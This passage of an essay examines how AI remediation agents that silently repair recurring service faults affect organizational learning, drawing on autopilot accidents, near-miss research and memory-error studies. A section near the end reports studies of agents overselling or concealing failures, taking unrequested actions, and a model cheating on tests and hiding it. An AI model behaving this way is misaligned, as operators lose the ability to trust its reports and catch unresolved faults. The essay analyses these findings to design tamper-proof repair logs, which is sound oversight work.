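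In the payment service, this loop could end with a change that discards the unneeded objects and a request for the engineer on call to review it. The engineer would then learn of the leak and could remove its cause, so the repair would not be quiet even though agents had done nearly all the work. Recurring fixes get extra attention because the agents put them in a waiting column with a note on what needs checking, and the engineer on call gets a message. In Hewitt and Chreim's hospital interviews, by contrast, recurring problems got less attention.

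Salem gives no figures on how well the loop works. A code change may also miss the cause, as with the agent in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), which repeatedly announced a cause, shipped a fix and then withdrew it. LaunchDarkly wants to go further, with an agent that looks at a spike in errors and decides whether to page anyone. That would let engineers sleep, but they might hear about fewer faults unless the agent opened a ticket for the ones it didn't page them about.

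All of these accounts come from companies describing their own systems. Microsoft and Amazon sell the agents they describe, and LaunchDarkly's article ends by inviting readers to join a waiting list for its tools. A company has little reason to publish an account of a deployment that went badly. The accounts are good evidence of how the companies designed their agents, but much weaker evidence of what the agents have done for the organizations that use them.

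### Learning to repair and learning to prevent

Even if every reported figure is right, faster mitigation is not evidence that failures recur less often. Suppose the payment service fails ten times a month and takes 50 minutes to restore each time. Cutting that time by 44 percent, to 28 minutes, would help customers, but the service would still fail ten times a month.

The average time to mitigate can even get worse when a company learns. In a month with nine repeats of a familiar fault, each mitigated in ten minutes, and one new fault that takes two hours, the average is 21 minutes. If the team removes the cause of the familiar fault, only the new one is left and the average rises to 120 minutes, although the company now has one incident a month instead of ten. A manager who judged the team by this average would think its performance had become much worse.

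Google's published example of its feedback loop has a similar limitation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show two runs of AI Operator side by side. In one, the agent diagnosed and mitigated the problem correctly. In the other, it got the cause wrong and the mitigation failed, so the judge wrote a critique of its reasoning and filed a bug with a plan for improving AI Operator. The service that broke might need a correction too, but the example includes only the one for the agent. The judge was also responding to a failed run, and it would have nothing to criticize if an agent restarted the leaking service successfully.

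Other systems learn in much the same way. *OpsAgent* became more accurate on a separate set of test incidents as it processed more cases. Lenovo's system is therefore better at recognizing a full disk, which is useful but doesn't stop disks from filling up. At Kiro, the agent turns closed tickets into an archive that it searches first in later investigations. Somarouthu writes that "the next identical alarm starts where the last one left off," which assumes that the same alarm will recur.

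*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an agent that helps improve a team's runbook, the document that tells engineers how to respond to each kind of incident. After an engineer resolves a ticket, the agent compares its own first assessment with what the engineer did. It treats the difference as a gap in the runbook and suggests an edit. This passes knowledge to other engineers as well as to the agent, but the knowledge is still mainly about how to respond to incidents.

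All of this counts as organizational learning under Argyris and Schön's definition, because the organization changes how it acts and the change becomes part of its records and routines. Companies can therefore learn from what their agents do, as this view holds. But they can keep getting better at repairing a fault without making it less common.

The records can also contain wrong lessons. Somarouthu reports that Kiro's system for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending, and wrong lessons got into the store. D'Antonio and Xie advise against giving an agent direct access to its own feedback, because an agent that reads its own mistakes will convince itself to suggest bad solutions. An error in a hospital's or factory's records can mislead people too, but an agent may apply a wrong lesson to every later incident of the same kind.

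### Agents that file and fix service bugs

Supporters can reply that these methods can also be applied to failures outside the agent. An agent that can file a bug about its own reasoning can also file one about a memory leak, and several companies have built tools that do something like this.

Google's engineers have a command-line assistant that can file the action items from an incident report as bugs and assign them to the relevant engineers. Malesevic and Heiser, who co-wrote the Google paper, also wrote a companion article, *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations*, which describes a system that labels each past incident with categories of risk, partly so that engineers can see which areas most need work. But these tools start from known incidents. If a leak never causes an outage, there is no incident report, so the assistant has no action items to file.

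Microsoft advertises a more direct route, in which its agent opens an issue in GitHub, where many teams keep their code, and a coding assistant proposes a patch. Microsoft says this helps teams "reduce repeat incidents" but gives no figure with the claim.

AWS's *Proactive incident prevention*, the documentation for an agent sold by Amazon's cloud business, gives the most developed version of this view. By default, the agent reviews recent investigations once a week and looks for changes that would prevent whole classes of incident. Each recommendation lists the incidents that prompted it. If the remedy involves code, the agent can also write a specification that a team can hand to a coding agent, with the files to change and the tests to run.

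The review covers investigations as well as outages, so it could detect the payment service's leak from ten investigations a month, provided the agent investigated before each restart. It could also address deeper causes, because one of its four categories of recommendation covers testing and the software release process. In principle, the agent could suggest changing how the payments team checks its code for leaks.

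Agents may help less with rare faults. An agent may remove a recommendation after about six weeks if nobody has marked it to be kept and no new incident has occurred that it would have prevented. This keeps the list short and relevant, but the agent could remove a recommendation about a security certificate that expires once a year long before the next expiry.

### The missing evidence on recurrence

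No published study appears to compare how often faults recurred before and after an organization deployed remediation agents. Operators report how many incidents their agents handled, how quickly and how accurately. Malik, for example, reports that agents took unnecessary action in fewer than 5 percent of cases, but does not report whether the incidents they resolved recurred.

The closest evidence to a before-and-after comparison is one sentence in a collection of customer accounts published by AWS. Nine teams at Amazon Ads used AWS's agent in April and May 2026. Investigation time fell by 58 percent and average time to resolution improved by 33 percent, while "incident volume remained stable." The account presents the stable volume as a strength, since it means the teams did not become faster merely because they had fewer incidents. It also means there was no reported fall in incidents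 despite much faster investigation. However, two months is a short time to find causes, correct them and see the effect, and the total could have stayed stable because repeat incidents fell while new faults rose.

In a seemingly more favorable account from the same collection, Applied Data Finance, an American lender, says the agent reduced its support cases by up to 60 percent. That may not mean its systems fail less often, since a company can also open fewer cases because the agent answers its questions.

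D'Antonio and Xie provide weekly ticket counts, which are rare in this literature. They followed eight on-call engineers at AWS for 17 weeks and 232 tickets. In the first eight weeks the agent only posted an initial assessment on each ticket, and in the next nine it also suggested edits to the runbook. Monitoring systems raised 68 tickets in the first period (8.5 a week) and 135 in the second (15 a week). This is poor evidence that the agent made matters worse, because the study has no figures from before the agent arrived, and one incident could raise several tickets, which the researchers could not reliably match up. The counts also provide no evidence that better instructions made faults rarer. D'Antonio and Xie set out to measure resolution times and documentation quality, and they don't regard even those results as conclusive.

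Some companies may already have the data for a proper comparison. AWS advises customers to watch whether similar incidents decrease after they implement a recommendation. Customers can also mark each recommendation as implemented so that the agent can measure its effect over time. The AWS documentation doesn't report any results.

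## The view that silence does the harm, and how agents can be built to report

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that accidents in highly automated workplaces usually result from too little feedback, though people often blame too much automation. He observed that automatic equipment works well in normal conditions but gives people little information about what it is doing. When conditions become too difficult for the equipment, people have to take over a problem they haven't watched develop. Norman published the paper in a book in 1990 and about fifteen years later still considered it relevant, because automation was moving into cars.

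The view that silence rather than repair harms learning applies Norman's argument to remediation agents by inference. Norman wrote about whether a crew can keep control of an aircraft during one flight, whereas an organization may take months to learn from its repairs.

### Two flights and a first officer

In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine at about 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The uneven thrust pulled the plane to the right, and the autopilot turned the control wheel left to compensate. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses the flight recorder to reconstruct what followed. In little more than a minute, the autopilot turned the wheel from 7 degrees left to 22.9 degrees, the most it could apply. The plane had stayed almost level until then, but now it began to roll slowly to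 the right while the captain concentrated on the falling airspeed. By the time he switched off the autopilot, about a minute later, the plane was banking at 64 degrees. It fell more than 31,000 feet before he could stabilize it. The plane landed safely, but two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

In Norman's account, the crew didn't know about the problem until the autopilot reached its limit, and then had too little time to find the cause. The NTSB found instead that the flight engineer had told the captain the engine had failed, and that the crew had more than three minutes to respond, which it considered ample. It attributed the accident mainly to the captain, who was preoccupied with the malfunction and didn't monitor his instruments properly. It named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

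The captain didn't know how much the autopilot was correcting. At first, the only signs of worsening control were the airspeed and the turning wheel, and his hands were not on the wheel. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. The crew already knew about the engine, but a message that the autopilot had almost no correction left might have prevented the dive. The flight fits a pattern that Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call decompensation, in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt as the demands on it mount.

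Norman's second autopilot case ended better. The captain of a three-engine airliner reported to NASA in 1987 that the second officer had noticed the fuel level falling in one tank, although all three engines were drawing from another. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the plane started to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and the autopilot had been compensating for an imbalance of about 2,000 pounds.

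In both cases the wheel had moved in plain view. Norman later took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator, where the second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the captain's report. A repair log that nobody reads has the same weakness, because it makes the problem visible without drawing anyone's attention to it.

Norman asks what would have happened if each captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would have made the same corrections, but would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," and wondered aloud why. Someone can make such a remark without knowing the cause. The second officer who mentioned the fuel gauge didn't know what was wrong, but the remark was enough to make the captain look.

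A remediation agent could make the same kind of remark if it has access to its own history. A first officer remembers the last correction, but without that history, an agent that treats each alert as a new incident can't report that it restarted the same service three nights ago.

People can also leave each other uninformed, as in Norman's third case. In 1979, a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the landing approach. The first officer said the plane was too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered, so the silence didn't alarm him. An agent that sends messages only after repairs creates a similar ambiguity, because a week without messages could mean that nothing broke or that the reporting had failed. A weekly summary that gives the number of repairs, even when it is zero, would remove this ambiguity and take little effort.

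Norman thought it understandable that designers neglect feedback, since the equipment works without it. A designer whose task is to keep a plane level has finished when the plane stays level. He also doubted that anyone in 1989 knew how to do much better. A competent programmer could write a warning for one known problem, such as a fuel imbalance, but nobody could build a system that would notice an unforeseen trend and mention it as naturally as a colleague would. This obstacle is now smaller, because agents built on language models can read many kinds of data and describe an oddity in plain words.

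### Reporting effort as well as faults

Aviation guidance now includes something close to what Norman wanted. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), under the heading "bark before bite," advises makers of autopilots and similar systems to consider an alert when the autopilot holds a sustained correction to one side, for example because of uneven thrust or a fuel imbalance. The alert should come early enough for the crew to take over, and the agency prefers the autopilot to stay on until they do.

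A remediation agent can likewise report how much repairing it does while it continues to make repairs. It could track repairs per week, attempts per fault or the time between restarts. Suppose the payment service's memory starts to fill in two days instead of three. The restarts still work and customers still notice nothing, but the agent now restarts the service fifteen times a month instead of ten, and it can report that increase to the payments team.

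In the earlier example, the company's faults grow by 5 percent a week and the agent makes 19 repairs in the starting week. If the agent alerts an engineering manager when weekly repairs reach 1.5 times that number, or 28.5, the alert goes off in week 9. That week the agent makes 29 or 30 repairs, and people still see only one or two faults. The agent doesn't reach its limit until week 33, so the company has 24 weeks to find out why faults are increasing.

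This works only if the starting number stays fixed. If the agent compared each week with the average of the previous four, it would find an increase of about 13 percent every time and never raise the alert. Norman suggested that an autopilot could signal when it was compensating more than usual, or at least more than when the crew first switched it on. A slow trend like this one calls for the comparison with the start. But a fixed starting number goes out of date. A company that doubles the number of services it runs will probably need more repairs even if each service is as reliable as before, so someone has to adjust the number from time to time.

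Repairs are also a steadier measure than visible faults because there are more of them. A company that averages 19 repairs a week could set an alarm for weeks with 29 or more. If faults occur independently and at random and are not becoming more common, the alarm will go off in about 2 percent of weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. An alarm for the same percentage rise in visible faults would be useless, because a count that averages one a week often doubles by chance.

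However, an alert on rising effort will miss a fault that recurs at a steady rate, such as the original leak with its restart every third night. To catch such faults, the company needs a record of individual repairs.

### A record of each repair

A useful record contains enough information for someone who wasn't there to decide whether the cause deserves attention. The table shows an invented entry for the payment service.

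| Field | Example | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Memory use above 90 percent at 2:04 a.m. | Monitoring system |
| Action | Restarted one copy of the service | Execution log |
| Suspected cause | Latest release never discards certain objects | Agent's judgment, marked as unconfirmed |
| Times repeated | Tenth restart in 30 days | Count from the execution log |
| Likely harm without repair | Failed card payments from about 2:15 a.m. | Agent's estimate |
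| Owner of the cause | Payments team | Company's list of who owns each service |

All this information is easy to store but harder to get right, especially in the last two rows. Nobody can observe the harm that a repair prevented, so the agent has to estimate it. Estimates that are always alarming soon become useless. The list of owners may be out of date, or the cause may be in software that another team maintains.

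Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026) propose a similar record in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, as part of a design for agents that repair data pipelines, the chains of programs that move and process a company's data. The record stores the symptoms, diagnosis, action, approval and outcome of each incident. It also notes whether a person confirmed the recovery or only an automatic check did, since a system sometimes recovers by coincidence and later investigators could mistake this for a successful repair. They have not tested the design in operation.

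Eshun and colleagues' approach to repeated repairs is more debatable. In one of their examples, a task gets stuck because the cloud provider has shut down the machine it was running on. The agent finds three identical incidents in its records, all resolved by clearing the task and running it again, so it does the same, and a person reads a message about it afterwards. Once a repair has recurred often enough, they suggest turning it into a fixed rule that runs without a language model. This makes the repair cheaper and more predictable, but the task will still get stuck the next time a machine disappears. Four successful uses of a repair are good evidence that it works, but they are equally good evidence that nobody has removed the cause.

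### Tasks, limits and expiry dates

A company can use the same count to send the problem to someone who can solve it. A program groups repairs that share a service, a symptom and an action. When a group reaches three within 30 days, the program opens a task for the owner of the suspected cause and attaches the records. It would open the task for the leak on day 9 and add later restarts to that task instead of opening new ones.

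The main drawback is the time it takes the owner. Grouping faults too broadly can also put unrelated memory problems in one task, while grouping them too narrowly can split one leak into several faults, none of which reaches a count of three. A count doesn't measure how serious a fault is. If a repair narrowly prevents the loss of a night's payments, the team should hear about it the first time.

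Opening a task doesn't ensure that anyone removes the cause. The engine that failed on the China Airlines flight had lost thrust on two flights in the preceding four days. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and promptly reported the failure in the logbook. After the first failure, mechanics inspected the engine and drained a fuel filter. After the second, they replaced several parts, ran the engine on the ground and found it normal. The next day it failed again at 41,000 feet. Investigators later found that it had been getting too little fuel to accelerate properly. The mechanics' work hadn't cured the problem, although the NTSB found that the airline had followed the maintenance rules.

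A company can guard against this by keeping a task open until the fault has been absent for much longer than it usually takes to return. For the leak, that might be a month without a restart.

A stricter design requires a person's approval after a set number of identical repairs. In a sample policy from Eshun and colleagues, an agent may retry a failed task on its own up to five times a day for each pipeline. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also recommend rate limits on agents, to prevent runaway loops. A daily limit would never affect the payment service, which needs a restart only every three days. With a limit of five restarts in 30 days, the sixth restart, on day 18, would need approval.

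Customers may suffer while the agent waits for a reply. At Google, agents typically have only about two minutes to gather information about a new alert, because any delay in mitigation is harmful. An engineer who has to wake up and read a request will take longer. But a recurring fault is often predictable, so the agent can ask early. If it sends the request after the fifth restart, on day 15, the payments team has three days to correct the leak or approve another five restarts. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. For a payment service, it would make sense for the agent to restart it anyway and send the request to someone more senior. When a fault is sudden and the repair is safe, the agent should act first and report afterwards.

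Approval may also become a formality. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that as AI multiplies the amount of code, engineers who try to review every line will tire and start rubber-stamping. The same would probably happen with restarts if requests were frequent and nearly always reasonable. One remedy is to ask for approval rarely, and to make the approver decide both whether to allow the repair and what to do about the cause of the failure.

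Repairs that leave the system changed can have expiry dates. An agent might double the memory available to the payment service, so that the memory fills in about six days instead of three, or switch off the feature that creates the unneeded objects. The Google paper recommends relying heavily on switches that turn features off, because when many changes go out in quick succession, returning to an older version can also remove other people's bug fixes and security patches. But a switch is easy to forget, and an expiry date means that a named person has to remove, replace or renew the temporary fix.

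If the fix ended on that date, the fault would come back, perhaps in the middle of the night. It would be safer to open a task a week or two ahead and remove the fix during working hours, when engineers can watch what happens. Teams may still keep renewing the same fix, but each renewal records who made the decision. A restart leaves nothing in place to expire, but the agent's permission to perform restarts can expire.

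### Stopping the line

Toyota goes further than any of these designs. In *Strategies for Learning from Failure*, Edmondson (2011) describes how a worker on a Toyota assembly line who spots a problem, or even a possible one, pulls a rope called the andon cord, which immediately starts an effort to diagnose and solve it. If the problem is solved in less than a minute, production continues. Otherwise the line stops until people have understood and resolved the failure, despite the lost revenue.

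A literal copy of the andon cord would take the payment service offline until someone fixed the leak, which would hurt customers far more than the leak does. The company's process for releasing software is a better match for the assembly line. When Toyota stops a line, it avoids building more defective cars, but it doesn't take away the cars people already drive. Similarly, a company could let the agent keep restarting the payment service but block new releases of that service until an engineer fixed the leak. Customers could still pay, but the block would delay new features, and the company would need an exception for security patches.

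Even this block would be too much for most faults. If every repair triggered it, an agent that makes 19 repairs a week would stop releases nearly three times a day. The block makes more sense for a fault that has passed its repeat threshold and whose task no one has worked on for several weeks.

Edmondson cautions that methods for learning from failure don't transfer automatically from one kind of work to another. She notes that statistical process control, which detects unusual variation in predictable, high-volume work such as car manufacturing, is poorly suited to random and invisible glitches such as software bugs. Her caution applies less to recurring faults than to one-off ones, because a leak that has needed ten restarts is hardly random and a repair record makes it visible.

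### Keeping notices few enough to read

The most serious objection to all this reporting, which Norman raised himself, is that people may stop paying attention to it. He compared the feedback systems of his day to a nagging back-seat driver. He called the overuse of alarms a good example of how not to inform people, and blamed designs in which each instrument has a single threshold and sounds its own buzzer.

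Aircraft makers and other commenters made a similar point when the FAA consulted them about autopilot alerts. According to *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a 2001 FAA policy statement, they were concerned that some of the conditions proposed as triggers fell within normal flight, so useful alerts would be hard to provide without frequent nuisance alarms. The FAA agreed that makers had to design the alerts carefully, and it limited the alerts mainly to conditions that last or build up over time, such as an autopilot that has been close to its maximum correction for a specific period. It also asked makers to watch for "rippling," in which one condition sets off several alerts that may drown out the important one.

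Both ideas suit software. One failing database can lead an agent to repair dozens of services that depend on it, but engineers need only one notice, about the database. Waiting for a condition to last before sending an alert also removes most false alarms. Suppose a large company applies the 1.5-times alert separately to 200 services, each averaging 19 repairs a week. Chance alone will cause about four false alarms a week. Requiring two high weeks in a row reduces that to about four a year. In the worked example, this would delay the real alert from week 9 to week 10, or somewhat later if the weekly numbers vary by chance.

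Notices also differ in urgency. The FAA distinguishes a warning, which calls for immediate action, from a caution, which calls for immediate awareness and perhaps action later. Most repair reports are less urgent than either, because the agent has already restored the service. They can go in a weekly summary or the owner's task queue, and an agent needs to wake someone only when it is close to its limit or can't make a repair. Lenovo has nearly 140 routine incidents a day, which is too many to read a message about each, but a weekly list of the ten most frequent types would fit on one page.

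One commenter complained to the FAA of the opposite problem, that pilots would rely on the alerts and watch the aircraft less closely. The FAA replied that the alerts were an added safeguard for vigilant crews, since pilots had sometimes missed signs of trouble. The complaint has less force for remediation agents, because usually nobody is watching at two in the morning.

### How accurately agents report their own work

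An agent that reports every repair is useful only if the reports are true. Recent evidence on this comes mostly from coding agents. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic released with those models in June 2026. The rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for the company's earlier Sonnet 4.6. If those figures are a guide, how reliable an agent's reports are depends heavily on its model.

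*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents in ordinary use and found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of sessions. Overselling includes declaring an unfinished task done, overstating certainty and concealing errors that are still occurring. This figure and Anthropic's measure different things, so the lower one isn't evidence of further improvement.

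Neither figure is about repairs to running services. If 1.8 percent of repair reports were similarly misleading, the company in the example, with its 19 repairs a week, would receive one such report about every three weeks. The reports in which an agent falsely claimed success would be especially damaging, because the repair would have failed or been left incomplete, which is when the owner most needs to know.

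Repair work may also put agents in the situations where they are most likely to misreport. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and conflicting sources of information, which are common during an outage. It describes agents that concealed their failures and took actions nobody had asked for without reporting them. The evaluator METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tests and then tried to hide it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

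A repair record should therefore take as much as possible from execution logs, which the systems that carry out an agent's commands write automatically. This is fairly easy at Google because the separate Actuation Agent tracks each action and checks the infrastructure itself to see whether the mitigation succeeded, so Google doesn't have to rely on AI Operator's own report. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also want each action to leave a complete record that nobody can alter. Eshun and colleagues propose the same for their pipelines, with approvals included in the record. The agent that makes the repairs should have no permission to edit these logs.

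A program can then compare the agent's account with the log and flag any repair missing from the account. It can confirm from the log that the agent restarted the payment service at 2:04, but not that a leak had filled the memory or that customers would otherwise have lost their payments. An engineer could investigate a random sample of the agent's explanations to estimate how often they are right. At 19 repairs a week, checking one in twenty would mean about one investigation a week.

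## Whether noticing small failures prevents large ones

Reading and checking repair records is worth engineers' time only if small failures help them prevent large ones. If they don't, an agent that hides a few hundred restarts a year hides little of value. The signal view would then be much weaker, and the reports recommended under the third view would mostly waste people's attention.

Noticing small failures can help prevent large ones only if they share causes and the people who see the small failures treat them as warnings. Research on organizations is mostly about how people respond to small failures. The best evidence on shared causes comes from computer memory and mines.

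### Small losses and spectacular failures

Sitkin (1992), in *Learning Through Failure*, argued that organizations learn well from small losses because these can get people's attention without making them defensive. Success gives people little reason to look for problems, and disaster makes them defend themselves. Psychological research supports part of this. According to *You Think Failure Is Hard?*, people who feel threatened by a failure tune out and miss the information in it. But even an unthreatening failure is hard to learn from, because people have to infer from it what not to do, whereas a success shows them something that works.

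If Sitkin is right, organizations should be able to learn well from an agent's repairs, since no customer has suffered and nobody has to explain an outage. Sitkin was writing about organizations of people, so extending the argument to AI agents is an inference.

Evidence from rocket launches is less encouraging about learning from small failures. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai found that launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. But the size of a failure also affected how well they learned. According to a university press release, *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), organizations that "fail spectacularly" often do better in the long run. If organizations need a spectacular failure to learn, they may learn little from small ones, whether or not an agent hides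 them.

The launch study can't settle whether noticing small failures prevents large ones, though. The press release describes failures in that industry as high profile and hard to conceal, so the study has nothing comparable to a restart at two in the morning. According to Morgan in *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Madsen recommends drawing lessons from smaller, less costly mistakes, but this advice is not a finding of the study.

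Organizations do not always learn from large failures either. The Space Review describes a Delta rocket lost in 1986 to a simple wiring problem. Special teams then inspected the wiring of existing boosters, ran tests, and developed new tools and procedures to prevent damage. Twelve years later, another rocket failed because of the same type of problem.

A review by Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet groups the research on learning from failure under opportunity, motivation and ability. When an agent repairs failures quietly, people lose the opportunity to learn from them. Reporting the repairs restores that opportunity, but people may still lack the motivation to act on a failure that did no harm.

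### Near misses that look like successes

Near misses are worth studying in commercial aviation because accidents have become so rare. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, put the risk for US airlines at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers and asked whether the industry could still improve. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), the study found that airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only where there were obvious signs of major risk.

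Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines learned from near misses involving onboard fires and ice on the wings, both of which had led to accidents before. They paid less attention to planes that rolled on the runway when they should have been standing still, which had not yet caused an accident. Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those "considered benign might be slipping through the cracks."

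Near misses, then, seem to look dangerous because of past accidents. If a company's agent is very good at preventing one kind of outage, its engineers might never see the accident that would make them take the repairs seriously. This is an inference from airlines to software, and an incident at another company might be enough to convince them, since airlines also learned from each other's accidents.

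Experiments suggest that a near miss can make people bolder. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer, even though the statistical risk is unchanged. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group accepted more risk.

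Unlike a near miss between planes, which may end safely by luck, a restart that clears an agent's service memory works for a known reason and will probably work again. Forty successful restarts therefore give an engineer some reason to feel safer, but less than it seems. If one restart in twenty failed, the payment service would have an outage about every two months, and there would still be a 13 percent chance of forty successes in a row.

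How a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and prepare better when they see it as one that almost did. A weekly summary that reads "10 restarts, 100 percent successful" encourages complacency. Describing one of those restarts as "Card payments came within ten minutes of failing" is more likely to make someone look for the leak, provided the estimate is honest.

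### Corrected errors in computer memory

Computer memory is a better place to test whether small failures share causes with large ones. A server's memory stores extra bits with its data. With a common type of code, the hardware can use those bits to correct one wrong bit in a block, but when two are wrong it can only detect the error. After a corrected error, software on the server keeps running normally. An uncorrectable error typically crashes the machine or forces a shutdown. In many data centers the hardware also counts corrected errors, so anyone who reads the log can see repairs that users don't notice.

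Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, analyzed memory error counts from most of Google's servers over nearly two and a half years. About a third of the machines had at least one corrected error a year, and 1.3 percent had an uncorrectable one. Depending on the type of machine, a memory module was 27 to more than 400 times as likely to have an uncorrectable error in a month with corrected errors as in a month without them. Between 65 and 80 percent of uncorrectable errors followed a corrected one in the same month.

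Despite those figures, most corrected errors were false warnings. After a corrected error, the chance of an uncorrectable one was only 0.1 to 2.3 percent a month. If a company replaced every module that had a corrected error, at least 97 of every 100 it discarded would have lasted the month. Schroeder and colleagues concluded that replacing modules on this basis alone makes sense only where downtime is very expensive.

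The link exists because many corrected errors are not random. A cosmic ray can flip a bit without damaging the hardware, but a defective cell produces errors repeatedly. Modules that had one corrected error were 13 to 228 times as likely as others to have another in the same month, so Schroeder and colleagues attribute a large share of the errors to permanent defects. An error caused by a defect looks the same as a random one until it recurs.

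*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a dissertation based on Facebook's data centers, describes software that flags a server for repair after more than 100 corrected memory errors in a week. About 46 percent of servers with errors went in for repair each month. Corrected errors affected 69 times as many servers as uncorrectable errors did. The ratio was 25 at Google, where technicians replaced modules only after an uncorrectable error. Based on this difference, the dissertation suggests that early repair may cut uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 2.8. This is probably the best field evidence that acting on small, already repaired failures prevents large ones. But the two companies used different memory in different years, and either difference could account for some of the gap.

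Engineers also learned about the causes of failures from the same logs, finding that four-gigabit chips failed 1.8 times as often as two-gigabit chips. Replacing a bad module protects only one server, but a company that considers this finding when it buys memory can protect every server it buys afterwards.

Counting errors is a crude way to predict failures, and newer methods also consider where the errors occur. *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used logs from about 250,000 Huawei servers to predict uncorrectable errors up to 30 days ahead. Most of the uncorrectable errors came from faults that affected a whole row or bank of memory cells, so corrected errors spread along a row are more worrying than the same number in one cell. The table gives one model's results on three types of processor. The last column combines the second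 and third.

| Processor | Failing modules with no corrected error first | Other failing modules that the model predicted | Alarms that were right | Share of all failing modules predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Purley | 27% | 80% | 54% | 58% |
| Intel Whitley | 58% | 54% | 46% | 23% |
| Huawei K920 | 18% | 57% | 51% | 47% |

About half the alarms were right, a far higher share than if Google had reacted to every corrected error. On the Whitley machines, however, more than half the failing modules gave no warning, so monitoring corrected errors would not have helped with those. Yu and colleagues suggest that the machines differ because they use different error-correcting codes. How much warning small failures give can therefore depend on how they are repaired.

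A warning can also be useful even if nobody removes the cause. Boixaderas, Vicente and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field*, studied the MareNostrum supercomputer in Barcelona, which had 4.5 million corrected memory errors and 333 uncorrectable ones in about two years. An uncorrectable error ends a calculation that may have been running for days. The error log was too long for anyone to read, but they trained a program to decide from it, and from the amount of work at risk, when to protect a running job, for example by saving its progress. Tested on the historical logs, the program reduced lost computing time by 54 percent.

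Better repair also prevents large failures directly. At Google, memory modules with a stronger code that can correct several neighboring bits had between a third and an eighth as many uncorrectable errors as modules with a weaker code. A company that weakened its repairs to get a clearer signal would lose this benefit. Judging by the memory logs, it probably doesn't need to, because the hardware can correct an error and count it at the same time.

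### Memory that corrects errors in secret

Some newer memory chips correct errors internally and send the corrected data to the processor's memory controller with no sign that anything was wrong (Patel, 2021, *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes*). According to *Cerberus* (2026), this lets manufacturers sell more of the chips they make, because chips with marginal defects look fault-free from the outside.

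The customer gets more reliable memory at low cost but finds it harder to investigate failures. When too many bits are wrong, the chip's correction may change others as well, and the resulting pattern of errors no longer matches the physical fault. Patel describes test engineers who can't easily trace an error to its cause, and system designers who add more protection than they need because they can't tell how bad the errors might get. He developed tests that recover much of the hidden information, and a small change to the chip that makes it easier to find the bits at risk. Most of the harm therefore comes from the missing information and not from the correction, as we would expect if the third view is right.

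Operators themselves can also discard evidence of small failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 graphics processors in a University of Illinois supercomputer. The system's logs omit single-bit errors because the hardware corrects them. A more serious memory error there, which the hardware had failed to contain, lasted 17 days because no monitoring prompted anyone to reset the processor.

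### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have argued for decades about whether minor accidents predict deaths. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 incidents without injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many took the triangle to mean that the ratio is fixed and that small and large accidents have the same causes, so that reducing the number of incidents without injury would reduce major injuries in proportion.

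Critics point out that Heinrich's original data are lost and that many deaths happen without a minor accident first. One of them complained in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* that Heinrich's ideas constrain people who try to prevent rare, severe accidents. A safety trainer answered that the critics take Heinrich too literally, and that most big accidents give people earlier chances to correct the hazard.

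Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the idea with data from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They estimated how much each additional incident in one year raised the odds of a death at the same mine in the next. In the table, a value of 1.08 means the odds were 8 percent higher.

| Additional incident in the previous year | Change in odds, considered alone | Change in odds, allowing for other incidents and hours worked |
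|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

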